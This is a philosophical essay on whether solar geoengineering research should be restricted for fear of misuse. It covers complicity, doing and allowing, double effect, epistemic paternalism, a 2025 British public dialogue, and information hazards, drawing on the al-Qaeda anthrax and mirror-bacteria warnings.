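In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably pursue it with greater zeal.

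If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Let h be the harm his work would add if nobody could replace him, r the chance that someone would, and k the harm that a replacement would do for each unit of harm done by George. By refusing, George prevents

h × (1 − r × k).

If someone is certain to replace George and would do as much harm as he would, refusing prevents nothing. If the replacement would do 50% more harm, the result is −0.5h, so refusing makes things worse. But if an equally harmful replacement is only 80% likely, George's refusal still prevents a fifth of the expected harm. Few engineers know how to build an aircraft that carries heavy loads into the stratosphere, so a specialist who says "someone else will do it anyway" may well be wrong.

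Williams denies that adding up the consequences settles the matter. He thinks that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that it is absurd to ask George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Gardner similarly describes a part of morality that concerns one's own participation and applies even when one cannot control the outcome. Courts also hold a person liable for a harm they caused even if someone else's act would have caused it a moment later.

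The excuse that refusing alone would change nothing is available to too many people. If ten engineers could each build a reckless government's aircraft, each could truthfully offer it, even though the government would get no aircraft if all ten refused. As Kutz argues about the airmen who bombed Dresden, a person can be blameworthy for taking part even if they made no difference.

Even so, George's case is only partly analogous to solar geoengineering. Chemical weapons are made to hurt people, while most people who study SAI hope to protect them, so a climate scientist need not give up a deep commitment to do the work. A scrupulous engineer might also do good by taking a job that a careless one would otherwise fill, for instance by insisting on a plan for phasing the programme out. AI companies defend their research similarly. This defence works only for people who would behave differently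 from their rivals, and they are not the best judges of whether they would.

### Doing, allowing and double effect

How bad it would be to contribute to deployment depends on how bad deployment would be. Scientists sometimes say that humanity is already changing the climate, so it can hardly be wrong to change it deliberately to reduce the danger. Morrow (2014) tests this argument against two moral doctrines in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*

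The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that it is worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen. *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens* (Holstein, 2015) describes Morrow's example of a wildfire that threatens the edge of a city. The government can put it out only by opening a dam, which would destroy a small town. Opening the dam would create a new threat rather than let an existing one continue, so it would have to avert very large damage to be justified. Morrow compares stratospheric aerosol injection to opening the dam and unchecked warming to letting the fire burn.

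The comparison is weakest on emissions. By Morrow's own definition, someone who sustains a harmful process is doing harm, like a person who throws lighter fluid on a fire, and Holstein notes that governments sustain the fossil fuel industry with subsidies. Holstein also objects that the story leaves out emissions cuts, which would be like a plane that could drop water on the fire.

Smith (2014), in *Redirecting Threats, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, replies that SAI redirects a threat rather than starting one. It turns away some of the sunlight that is overheating the planet, like a bystander who switches a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Smith accepts that changes in rainfall, the main worry for many critics, are a different matter. He compares them to splinters from the switched trolley that injure somebody beside the track, and thinks they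 may need the stronger justification that Morrow demands.

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to cause harm intentionally than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms* (Preston, 2017) lists four conditions under which causing harm as a side effect is less blameworthy: the goal must be good, the means acceptable, the harm unintended, and the good important enough to justify the harm. Preston thinks a well-meaning government that deployed aerosol injection could arguably meet all four, as could a poor country that burned coal to escape poverty.

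Preston also concludes, though he expects many readers to dislike it, that a government might be less to blame for a drought caused by stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) than for comparable harm from its emissions. He argues that the harms of emissions are more certain and that many emissions pay for luxuries, whereas a government might deploy SAI under something like duress, to prevent deaths. He stresses that this is only a comparison and does not make deployment permissible.

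However, some side effects are too close to the goal to count as unintended. Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped by rising water because a fat companion is stuck in the only exit. If they dynamite the exit, they can't plausibly say they meant only to clear the rock. Morrow argues that a harmful change in the climate is similarly close to the beneficial change SAI aims at, while the harms of warming are remote from the purpose of burning coal. Preston acknowledges the objection but doesn't settle it.

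Preston also assumes a benevolent government with strong evidence that SAI would do more good than harm. Critics of research expect neither, so double effect would give governments the weakest defence in the cases that most worry those critics. Researchers can use the doctrine more easily. A modeller aims at knowledge, and if a politician relaxes a climate policy, that is neither the modeller's goal nor a means to it. But the good she expects must justify the harm she foresees. This is roughly the issue in the third premise of the argument from predicted misuse, so double effect can reduce her blame only if the critics are wrong about that premise.

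### Responsibility for blocking research

People who stop research also affect what happens later. If warming brings a catastrophe that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could have eased, its victims might ask why nobody was ready. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer is often legally responsible for the drowning, whereas a passer-by who does nothing usually is not. A chemist who chooses to study batteries instead of aerosols resembles the passer-by, while a government that forbids other people's experiments is closer to the person holding back the lifeguard.

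The resemblance is imperfect because the lifeguard was about to save someone, whereas research might fail or show that SAI is useless, and a later government would still have to use the results well. Other people would also have emitted the greenhouse gases. But opponents of research cannot rely on this last point if they hold modellers responsible for what politicians do. If someone else's free choice cancels responsibility, neither modellers nor campaigners are responsible. If people are instead responsible for harm they could foresee, campaigners are responsible for the foreseeable harm of leaving people without a defence.

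What opponents of geoengineering can foresee is in dispute. Many are more confident than supporters that emissions cuts can still limit the danger with acceptable levels of suffering, according to Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*. Those who believe this on good evidence but turn out to be wrong may have an excuse. According to the post, some opponents are also more willing to risk suffering and violence for revolutionary social change. Anyone who knowingly accepted that risk on other people's behalf would have a much weaker excuse.

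Governments of countries with high emissions can less easily plead that they merely failed to help. The law is usually lenient about failures to help, but not when a person has caused the danger, and these governments helped cause climate change. They therefore have a duty to protect the people they have endangered. That duty doesn't necessarily require research, since they could cut emissions or pay for adaptation instead. But a government that refuses to do either will find it hard to defend blocking research as well.

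### Being to blame and having a reason

Suppose the modeller estimates a 10% chance of misuse, judges that the benefits are much larger, and publishes. If the misuse then happens, she may have done nothing wrong. The 10% chance was still a reason not to publish, but other reasons outweighed it. Conversely, an engineer who shares a reckless government's aims is to blame for building its aircraft, even if a rival was certain to build them otherwise, so that refusing would have spared nobody.

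The fourth premise of the argument from predicted misuse is about reasons, not blame, so critics do not need to accuse researchers of complicity. For most modelling, that accusation would be unfair. A funder can turn down an outdoor experiment because the risk of misuse is too high without implying that the scientists who proposed it have done anything wrong.

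## Whether withholding research is paternalistic

When a funder rejects a study because governments might misuse the findings, everyone else who might have read them stays ignorant too. The fifth premise of the argument from predicted misuse requires that a restriction not wrong these people. A natural objection is that it does, because whoever imposes it has decided, as a parent might, that politicians and voters can't be trusted with the facts.

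### What epistemic paternalism is

Ordinary paternalism interferes with people's choices for their own good, as seat belt laws do. Epistemic paternalism controls what people can learn, without their consent, for their own good. Alvin Goldman gave an early account of it in 1991. Michel Croce explains in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* that Goldman had in mind a more reliable person or group that uses its own judgement to protect others from error, preventing them from judging the matter as they think best. In the standard example, a judge keeps a defendant's earlier burglary convictions from the jury because jurors might conclude too quickly that he is guilty of the new charge. Withholding this information may make them more likely to reach the right verdict.

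In 2013 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defined an act as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant to make them epistemically better off, for example by sparing them false beliefs. Because the last condition concerns purpose rather than result, a judge whose ruling was meant to help the jury but misled it would still have acted paternalistically, though perhaps without justification.

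### Whom the restriction protects

Suppose a climate institute finds that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could cheaply offset half of the next fifty years' warming, and withholds the study because it expects ministers to relax their emissions targets. The institute interferes with the ministers' inquiry without consulting them, but it does so to protect farmers, islanders and people not yet born from what the ministers would do. It isn't trying to improve the ministers' beliefs, since the study is accurate, or their lives, since an excuse for delay might suit them very well. Similarly, a shopkeeper who refuses to sell a knife to a man who is threatening his neighbour is not being paternalistic towards him. Most proposals to withhold geoengineering research are also meant to protect other people from those who would misuse it, so the charge of paternalism mostly doesn't apply to them.

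In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Emma Bullock recognises an indirect form of epistemic paternalism, which restricts one person to benefit another. In her example, a tutor deceives a student about a surprise exam so that the student's classmates will learn more from her. The benefit there is still knowledge, whereas withholding research to spare a farmer a drought does not teach the farmer anything.

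Bullock also notes that the main aim of the jury rule may be justice. If so, the judge controls what the jurors hear partly to protect the defendant, and controlling information to protect a third party cannot be wrong in itself. But courts have safeguards that an institute lacks when it quietly shelves a study: the rules are public, lawyers for both sides can argue about each piece of evidence, and a higher court can review the ruling.

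The charge of paternalism does fit some cases. A critic might fear that an early model result, with a tidy map of a cooler world, would convince voters that the climate problem was solved. Those voters would be wrong and might support policies that hurt them. Someone who withheld the map to prevent this would meet all three of Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions for paternalism. To justify withholding it on his account, they would need evidence that everyone was highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. Their other reasons, including moral ones, would also have to favour the interference or at least not count against it. Both requirements are hard to meet here, because researchers could instead publish the map along with its uncertainties and the risk of drought, and people choosing a climate policy have a strong claim to see it.

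Croce adds that expertise in a subject does not qualify anyone to manage other people's inquiries. He imagines a brilliant mathematician who advises a student to work through a solved problem for himself, then forgets her advice and tells him the answer a week later. She knows the mathematics but pays no attention to what the student needs. Similarly, a climate modeller may understand aerosols well but have no special insight into how voters read maps.

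Bullock also argues that if knowledge is valuable only because it improves people's lives, then anyone who would withhold a truth for people's good must accept that it could also be right to lie to them for the same reason. She cites American officials who exaggerated the harms of drugs, for instance by suggesting that crack cocaine was instantly addictive. An opponent of geoengineering could be similarly tempted to overstate the dangers of SAI, hoping that frightened voters would demand emissions cuts.

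### Complaints that do not depend on paternalism

Ministers and voters can object to the institute's secrecy even if it was never meant for their own good. Climate policy is for governments and their citizens to choose. If the institute hides its study to keep the emissions targets in place, it takes part of that choice away from them, even if the policy it prefers is better.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when the people making the decision had no right to make it. A clerk who hides a village's location from a militia that means to burn it does not take over a decision the militia had a right to make. A country normally has the right to set its own carbon tax, even though its emissions also harm outsiders, but it has no right to take its neighbour's rainfall. The charge is therefore stronger when a country is expected to misuse the research by slowing its own climate policy than when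 it is expected to deploy the technology selfishly.

The institute might also manipulate its readers by publishing the simulations in which the rains fail and withholding those in which harvests improve. Every published sentence might be true, but readers who took the selection as representative would form the beliefs the institute had chosen for them. Enthusiasts who publish only the favourable simulations manipulate readers in the same way.

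A third complaint, that withholding research is disrespectful, seems less serious. People can feel insulted when someone predicts their behaviour instead of reasoning with them. But banks check borrowers' records without insulting them, and a prediction based on thirty years of climate policy need not express contempt. Secrecy is harder to defend to people who would have used the findings well. For example, an agriculture ministry in a drought-prone country loses a useful warning because another government would have acted recklessly.

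### Hiding results and never producing them

Three research groups could each leave ministers ignorant of the same cheap cooling method. The first has modelled the method but tells a parliamentary committee that no such results exist. The second has modelled it but doesn't publish the results. The third has spent its computer time on forest fires and never modelled the method. The effect on policy might be identical, but the groups have not behaved equally badly.

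The group that misleads the committee has lied to people entitled to an honest answer. Whether the group that keeps its results in a drawer has wronged anyone depends on what it owed. If it took public money on the understanding that it would publish, the public can complain. If it promised nothing, its silence is closer to that of the many scientists who never write up a doubtful result. The group that studied forest fires has not interfered with anyone's inquiry, because there is no evidence to withhold and other groups remain free to look. Its choice therefore does not meet Ahlstrom-Vij's first condition for paternalism, whatever its purpose. A legal ban does interfere, because it stops willing scientists from inquiring, and it needs someone with the authority to impose it.

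People probably have no general right to the results of research that nobody has done. A right to inquire is normally a right not to be interfered with, so it does not oblige anyone else to do the research or fund it. If people had a right to every discovery that might help them, a chemist who chose to study batteries would violate the rights of everyone who needed a malaria drug.

Some people may have a special claim, though. A company that has leaked solvent into a village's wells owes the villagers a test of the water, even though no result exists yet. Governments with high emissions have endangered people in a roughly similar way, and those people could reasonably demand to know what SAI would do to their rainfall, particularly if one of those governments was considering using it. It is harder to see why they would have a right to a design for the aircraft that would release the aerosols.

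The motive for not doing research also matters. A manufacturer that suspects its insulation is poisonous, and avoids testing it so that it can deny knowing of any danger, wrongs its customers even though it has no findings to hide. A government that blocked all modelling so that nobody could show SAI might help would deserve similar criticism, as would a company that hoped to sell SAI and refused to study its effect on droughts. A funder that openly prefers to spend its money on something else is much easier to defend, although explaining what it won't study, and why, may draw attention to the idea it is worried about.

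### Who decides that a response is a misuse

The institute in the earlier example assumed that relaxing an emissions target would be a misuse of its study, a policy judgement that people can reasonably dispute. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and takes less care to lock up. Like Wagner's driver with a seat belt, the owner may be acting sensibly, but here the insurer bears the loss. With geoengineering, the people who take less care and the people who bear the loss may live in different countries or centuries.

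Morrow asks why it would be bad if research reduced mitigation. He compares other policy portfolios with the "baseline portfolio", the mix of climate policies that governments would choose if nobody did further geoengineering research, and applies three ethical perspectives to identify which would be worse. Some invented figures illustrate how a reduction in mitigation could be either an improvement or a misuse.

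| Portfolio | Cost of emissions cuts | Remaining climate damage | Harm and risk from SAI | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Slightly smaller cuts, moderate SAI | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Much smaller cuts, heavy SAI | 10 | 50 | 55 | 115 |

Both portfolios with SAI include less mitigation than the baseline, but only the one with much smaller cuts increases the total burden. The total burden also isn't enough to decide which portfolio is better. If the moderate portfolio's 10 units of harm all fell on poor farmers who had emitted very little, someone who gives priority to the worst off might still prefer the baseline.

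Morrow thinks it is hard to know in advance whether research would lead governments to a worse portfolio, though the literature describes ways it could. He concludes that researchers should take precautions to make this less likely, but he does not treat the danger as a decisive reason against the research. In a 2015 lecture, described in *A Talk By David Morrow* (2015), he considered four objections to a modest research programme, including moral hazard and the fear that nobody could govern the technology, and judged further research morally permissible.

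Reynolds (2015) goes further in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, arguing that reducing mitigation in response to geoengineering could bring net benefits to people and the environment. When two things partly substitute for each other and one becomes cheaper, it usually makes sense to buy less of the other. In principle, geoengineering could even increase mitigation, because a society that saved money on climate damage would have more to spend on cutting emissions. In a conference version, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Reynolds calls a possible reduction in emissions cuts "both rational and beneficial". Like Wagner, Reynolds compares geoengineering with adaptation, which governments promote despite the same worry that it will weaken mitigation. Reynolds concludes that if climate policy aims to minimise climate risks, this worry is no ground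 for restricting research, but acknowledges three ways in which weaker mitigation could be harmful.

The economic argument shows that less mitigation need not be a mistake, but it is weaker when applied to research. Reynolds's claim about net benefits concerns the response to geoengineering that is already in use. Critics fear that governments will cut emissions less as soon as they hear of promising research, years before anyone knows whether SAI works. If it then proves unusable, the extra carbon dioxide will still be in the air. The argument also depends on the aim of minimising climate risks. Someone who thinks high emitters owe it to others to stop polluting will not accept cooling as a substitute, just as a factory can't meet its duty to stop poisoning a river by handing out water filters.

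Other writers disagree about how large the danger is and what it implies. In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, the law professor Albert Lin finds it likely that geoengineering would undermine existing climate efforts. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief on Wagner's website, accepts that geoengineering crowds out mitigation but denies that this is an excuse for not doing research. *From Moral Hazard to Risk-Response Feedback* (Jebari, Andrews and colleagues, 2021), which Morrow co-wrote, argues that moral hazard is not a useful concept in this debate.

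Reynolds's conclusion in effect leaves the burden of proof with those who want to restrict research, and Ahlstrom-Vij similarly places it on whoever wants to interfere. This seems right for concealment and bans, which override other people's choices. But it is too strict for a funder that declines to fund a project, since a funder must reject most proposals anyway and needs only a reasonable preference for something else. People who want to protect third parties also shouldn't always have to show that misuse is highly likely, because a small chance of a very large harm can be enough.

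### The British public dialogue

If experts have no special authority to say what counts as misuse, one remedy is to ask the public. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, did so in the autumn of 2025. Hopkins Van Mil, the agency that ran the exercise, published the results in March 2026 in *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue*.

UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* explains that a public dialogue, unlike a large survey, lets a small group learn from experts and question them before forming a view. The organisers of this dialogue sought 56 people, and 52 stayed for the whole process. A foundation that selects people by lottery picked them to broadly reflect the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, with extra places for religious people and some for people less worried about climate change. Each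 participant received £325. They spent more than 17 hours on the subject over four workshops and an online forum, and heard from 19 specialists in climate science, ethics, geopolitics and governance.

Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering, and some at first thought it sounded like science fiction. By the end, many strongly supported research, especially computer modelling. Participants disagreed about small outdoor experiments, and most were wary of large ones and of deployment. Only a few ruled out deployment, and many saw it as a last resort.

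Their support came with conditions. They wanted research to:

- do no harm to people or the environment;
- avoid distracting from emissions cuts;
- involve all countries, under international oversight;
- inform and involve the public;
- serve the public good and future generations;
- be honest, open and accountable.

They could not agree whether to exclude research for profit. They also proposed that local people should have to approve outdoor tests, and that rich countries should not use poor ones as a testing ground.

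These participants foresaw much of the misuse that critics predict. They worried that governments and fossil fuel companies would use the technology as an excuse, that powerful countries would ignore weak ones, and that somebody would turn it into a weapon. Yet many still wanted the research, and some asked for models of what would happen if countries refused to cooperate. They also opposed hiding bad news. One participant reasoned that if researchers kept quiet about negative effects to avoid scaring people, a leak would alarm the public more.

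All this is weak evidence of what the British public thinks. Hopkins Van Mil warns that nobody can extrapolate from the group to all UK publics, and the analysts reported themes instead of counting votes. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way on an evenly split question. This sample was not perfectly random, because it was drawn from people who had volunteered for earlier exercises of this kind, who may be unusually trusting of research or unusually interested in politics.

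The setting may also have influenced the answers. NERC was funding geoengineering research, and the main examples in the dialogue were its own modelling projects. Two of the scientists who spoke to the participants, James Haywood and Shaun Fitzgerald, each led one of those projects, and Haywood also sat on the group overseeing the dialogue. One participant said that hearing from someone doing the science "turned my whole mind in favour of it". The organisers did appoint an independent evaluator and invite ethicists and other specialists, whose remarks on power and influence made some participants reconsider. The results also broadly match those of earlier British exercises. But the dialogue did not explore outdoor experiments in depth, so it offers little guidance on the kind of research now most in dispute.

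The dialogue does show that people with no background in the subject can think about predicted misuse and still want the knowledge. This counts against withholding research on the grounds that ordinary people could not cope with it. It does much less to answer critics who predict misuse by ministers and oil companies.

### How funding steers the choice

Supporters of restriction can reply that funding research also influences what the public decides. Suppose a town council commissions detailed plans for a bypass but none for a railway. When the town votes, the bypass has a price, a route and engineers to defend it, while the railway is only an idea. The council has hidden nothing, but it has made a vote for the bypass much more likely. Britain's two public programmes will spend about £67 million on cooling methods. NERC had already chosen projects to fund when it asked the 52 participants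 how scientists should conduct such research. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* notes a related concern among scientists and ethicists that permitting research could make development and deployment more likely.

This reply shows that a funder cannot stay neutral by funding research. Refusing to fund it isn't neutral either, since that leaves later voters with fewer options and less knowledge of what the remaining ones would do. But the funder can explain its decision publicly and also pay for work on the alternatives and the dangers, so that people who disagree have reasons and evidence to work with.

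The people with most at stake may have no part in that argument. A British funder answers to British ministers, while a change in tropical rainfall would hurt people who can't vote in Britain or have not yet been born. Several participants in the dialogue raised this concern. One doubted that developing countries would have enough say, even over a test on British soil, and another asked, "How do you get 8 billion people to consent to SRM?" *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance* (Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2026) draws on controversial medical research to suggest an oversight mechanism, defined boundaries and specialised review. But nobody can ask everyone affected by a change to the planet's climate for consent, as a doctor can ask each patient in a trial.

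This is a strong objection to deployment and to any experiment with effects across borders. It is a weaker objection to modelling, which does not affect the weather and might give a poor country the evidence to oppose a rich one's plans, provided the poor country's scientists can see the data and have the means to use it. People who want to restrict research on behalf of those without a voice have not usually asked them either. A farming ministry in Mali that wanted to know how SAI would affect its rainfall, but could not afford to run the models, would have reason to object if British funders refused to pay for the modelling.

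## Harm from drawing attention to a dangerous option

A funder who doesn't want to hide any particular result may still worry about publicity. Every study, experiment and protest makes solar geoengineering more prominent, and a government that notices the option may misuse it even if the publicity contains no new information. The first premise of the argument from predicted misuse is that research makes a bad response more likely, and publicity is one way that could happen.

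### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues many kinds of information hazard but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of information.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013. Researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin for it yet existed.

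An idea hazard is the risk that a general idea will cause harm, even without the details. When the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, every other government learned that such a bomb would work, which made it more reasonable to spend money on building one.

An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a potent idea or fact that is already public. Bostrom explains that people who want to do harm have too many possible methods to investigate them all. Public alarm about one method narrows their search by suggesting that the method is feasible, that well-informed people take it seriously and that the intended victims fear it. For example, governments publicly renounced biological warfare in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own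 in the Second World War. The protocol had this effect without containing any science, so a treaty against solar geoengineering could also draw attention to the technology without disclosing anything technical.

### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' warnings

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to the head of its military committee that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how simple they were to produce. The message, which appears in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, came from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the American invasion. Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a November 1997 television interview in which the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of a biological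 agent could kill half the population of Washington.

This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because a would-be user explained in private how he became interested. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition, and Osama bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. The warnings probably didn't create al-Qaeda's wish for such weapons, but they may well have steered the group towards one kind.

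The programme then failed. It began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, its organisers struggled to recruit qualified scientists, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory when the American-led coalition invaded in 2001. The weapons were much harder to make than the warnings had led al-Zawahiri to believe. An attention hazard does harm by leading people to try something worse than they otherwise would have. Here the publicity may partly have wasted the group's time, but nobody giving a warning could count on that result.

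### Solar geoengineering before and after 2006

Scientists knew in principle how to cool the planet with sulfur long before many of them would discuss it. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko described the method in the 1970s, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo demonstrated the effect in 1991. No rule forbade research, but most climate scientists avoided it, largely because they feared it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Reputation may have mattered too. Bostrom describes a "signaling hazard" in which serious academics avoid topics that attract cranks, for fear of being taken for cranks themselves, which can leave important subjects without the ablest researchers.

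Crutzen's 2006 essay weakened this taboo, though the method it described was decades old. Much of the effect probably came from his reputation. He had won his Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, which sulfur particles would damage. Since he was willing to consider the idea, other scientists could conclude that it deserved study and that studying it would not ruin their careers, and politicians could conclude that it might work. Two years later, Newt Gingrich published an article proposing geoengineering in place of emissions cuts. That sequence is consistent with an attention hazard, but the climate bill that Congress was debating at the time might also have prompted the article.

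It is hard to say whether papers, experiments or protests have drawn the most attention since then. Papers seem to have mattered most among scientists and their funders. The Royal Society published its first major report on the subject three years after Crutzen's essay, and public funding followed. But the papers hardly reached the wider public. In 2025, most participants in the British public dialogue had never heard of solar geoengineering.

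Experiments get more press coverage than simulations, especially when people object to them. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment for solar geoengineering research, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the flight did not go ahead. Newspapers in several countries covered the dispute, so the protest probably spread the idea of geoengineering further than an uneventful test would have. Critics need not regret this, since people who first hear of a technology from its opponents also hear the objections. Governments that could afford deployment have advisers who read scientific reports, so they are unlikely to have learned of the technology from a protest.

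### When the method is already public

Supporters of research often reply that the basic method is already public, so further studies add knowledge of its side effects, not the idea itself. Bostrom thinks discussing a public idea can still do further harm, because discussion makes the idea more salient. He is right, but each mention normally adds less salience than the one before. Crutzen's essay helped bring a fringe subject into respectable science. One more modelling paper in late 2026, after two British funding programmes and a summit of more than 250 people, will hardly change which options a government notices. If the paper finds that the rains might fail, it also draws attention to a reason for restraint.

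The reply is less convincing for engineering. Nobody has built a fleet that could carry out stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) on a large scale. A finished aircraft design would be a data hazard because it would give a reckless government something it did not already have, however old and familiar Budyko's proposal is.

The harm from publicity also depends on who might misuse the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered facts can circulate widely when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because those people probably know them already or soon will. But publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have made it themselves.

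Lewis and colleagues write about biology, but their reasoning suggests that publicity about SAI does more to encourage mitigation deterrence than reckless deployment. Only a few governments could run SAI for decades, and their scientists already know about it. But any politician can use a hopeful headline as an excuse to delay emissions cuts, and many would not have thought of the excuse without the headline. Critics who fear delay therefore have a better reason to worry about attention than those who fear a rogue programme, though they still need evidence that the politicians would have cut emissions otherwise.

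### The warning about mirror bacteria

People who want to warn others about a dangerous option face a dilemma, because the warning also publicises the option. A group of 38 scientists faced this dilemma in 2024 over mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules.

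That December, *Science* published the group's warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to control it. They could not rule out that it would spread across many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

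Warnings about mirror life go back decades. *Opening remarks* (James Smith, 2025), delivered to a workshop at the US National Academies, lists a 1992 letter in *Science* that urged anyone hoping to synthesise life to consider the matter before starting, and a 2010 magazine article which noted that mirror life would have no predators. These warnings had little effect. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. The danger was public but obscure for more than thirty years, and its obscurity did nothing to stop the well-meaning scientists who were most likely to create the organism.

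In the accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, the scientists admit that publication "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development". They gave two reasons for going ahead:

- If nobody raised serious concerns, researchers with good intentions would probably create mirror bacteria eventually. They might even make some of the most dangerous modifications for harmless reasons, such as making the bacteria easier to grow.
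- The technical barriers are still high. Success within a decade would take many skilled scientists and a large budget, on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Reckless or malicious people would therefore need help from respectable scientists and funders, who could refuse it only if they knew of the danger.

Nobody knows how to build a mirror bacterium, so the authors had no recipe to leave out. The article describes possible routes only in outline, and they judged that disclosure would offer very little practical help in the near term to anyone who meant harm. They named the key components that they thought nobody should make, so that scientists would know what to avoid. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror-image molecules for medicine, and wanted research on non-mirror synthetic cells to continue.

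Calls for restraint followed quickly. The UK government's *Mirror life* summarises a January 2025 expert roundtable that stressed the difference between single mirror molecules, which may be useful, and anything that can reproduce itself. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Katarzyna Adamala said that almost everyone who had been interested in developing mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

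Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, by others who co-wrote the warning, argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and must become lasting policy. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start early on legislation and treaties because they take a long time. Mirror life still did not exist in November 2026, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) said that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years.

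If Adamala is right about her colleagues, publicity can persuade well-meaning people to stop. It is harder to judge whether this warning was safe, because a malicious reader might not act on it for decades. The UN's scientific advisers cautioned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, allowing more people to attempt it. Al-Zawahiri had gathered from earlier warnings that biological weapons were simple to produce, but this warning at least stressed that mirror bacteria would require large investments and major technical advances.

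Critics of solar geoengineering can't easily copy the public warning about mirror bacteria. Hardly anyone who believes that warning will want to make the bacteria, since they would threaten their makers along with everyone else. But a government that hears that stratospheric aerosol injection is cheap, fast and alarming to its rivals may want it more. The academics who called for a non-use agreement in 2022 were therefore drawing attention to a technology that is tempting as well as dangerous, though they had little choice, because governments can't agree to renounce it without anyone mentioning it.

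### When silence helps

Silence is most likely to help when few people know of the danger, others would find it hard to rediscover, and nobody needs publicity to defend against it. To see how these conditions work together, suppose that one in ten governments that notice a dangerous option would misuse it, and that open discussion lets others prevent a tenth of those misuses.

| Type of option | Chance that a government notices it if scientists stay silent | Chance that it notices if they discuss it openly | Chance of misuse with silence | Chance of misuse with open discussion |
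|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure and hard to rediscover | 10% | 60% | 1% | 5.4% |
| Already well known | 90% | 95% | 9% | about 8.6% |

Silence is much safer than open discussion for the obscure option and slightly more dangerous for the well-known one. If discussion prevented half of all misuses, it would be clearly better for the well-known option, but silence would still be safer for the obscure one.

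Governments already know about solar geoengineering, so research is now less likely to do harm by drawing their attention to it. That risk was greater before 2006, when few politicians had heard of it. The idea is also easy to rediscover, because every large volcanic eruption that cools the planet demonstrates it. Even a taboo that everyone observed would probably have only delayed interest.

Defences against misuse also depend on publicity. A country that might lose its rainfall needs published forecasts to object to a neighbour's plans, and voters who hear a politician call SAI a substitute for emissions cuts need to know why it isn't one. In the botulinum case, researchers withheld the genetic sequence, which limited the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin. Secrecy also made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it first seemed. When other laboratories eventually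 obtained the bacteria, their findings contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

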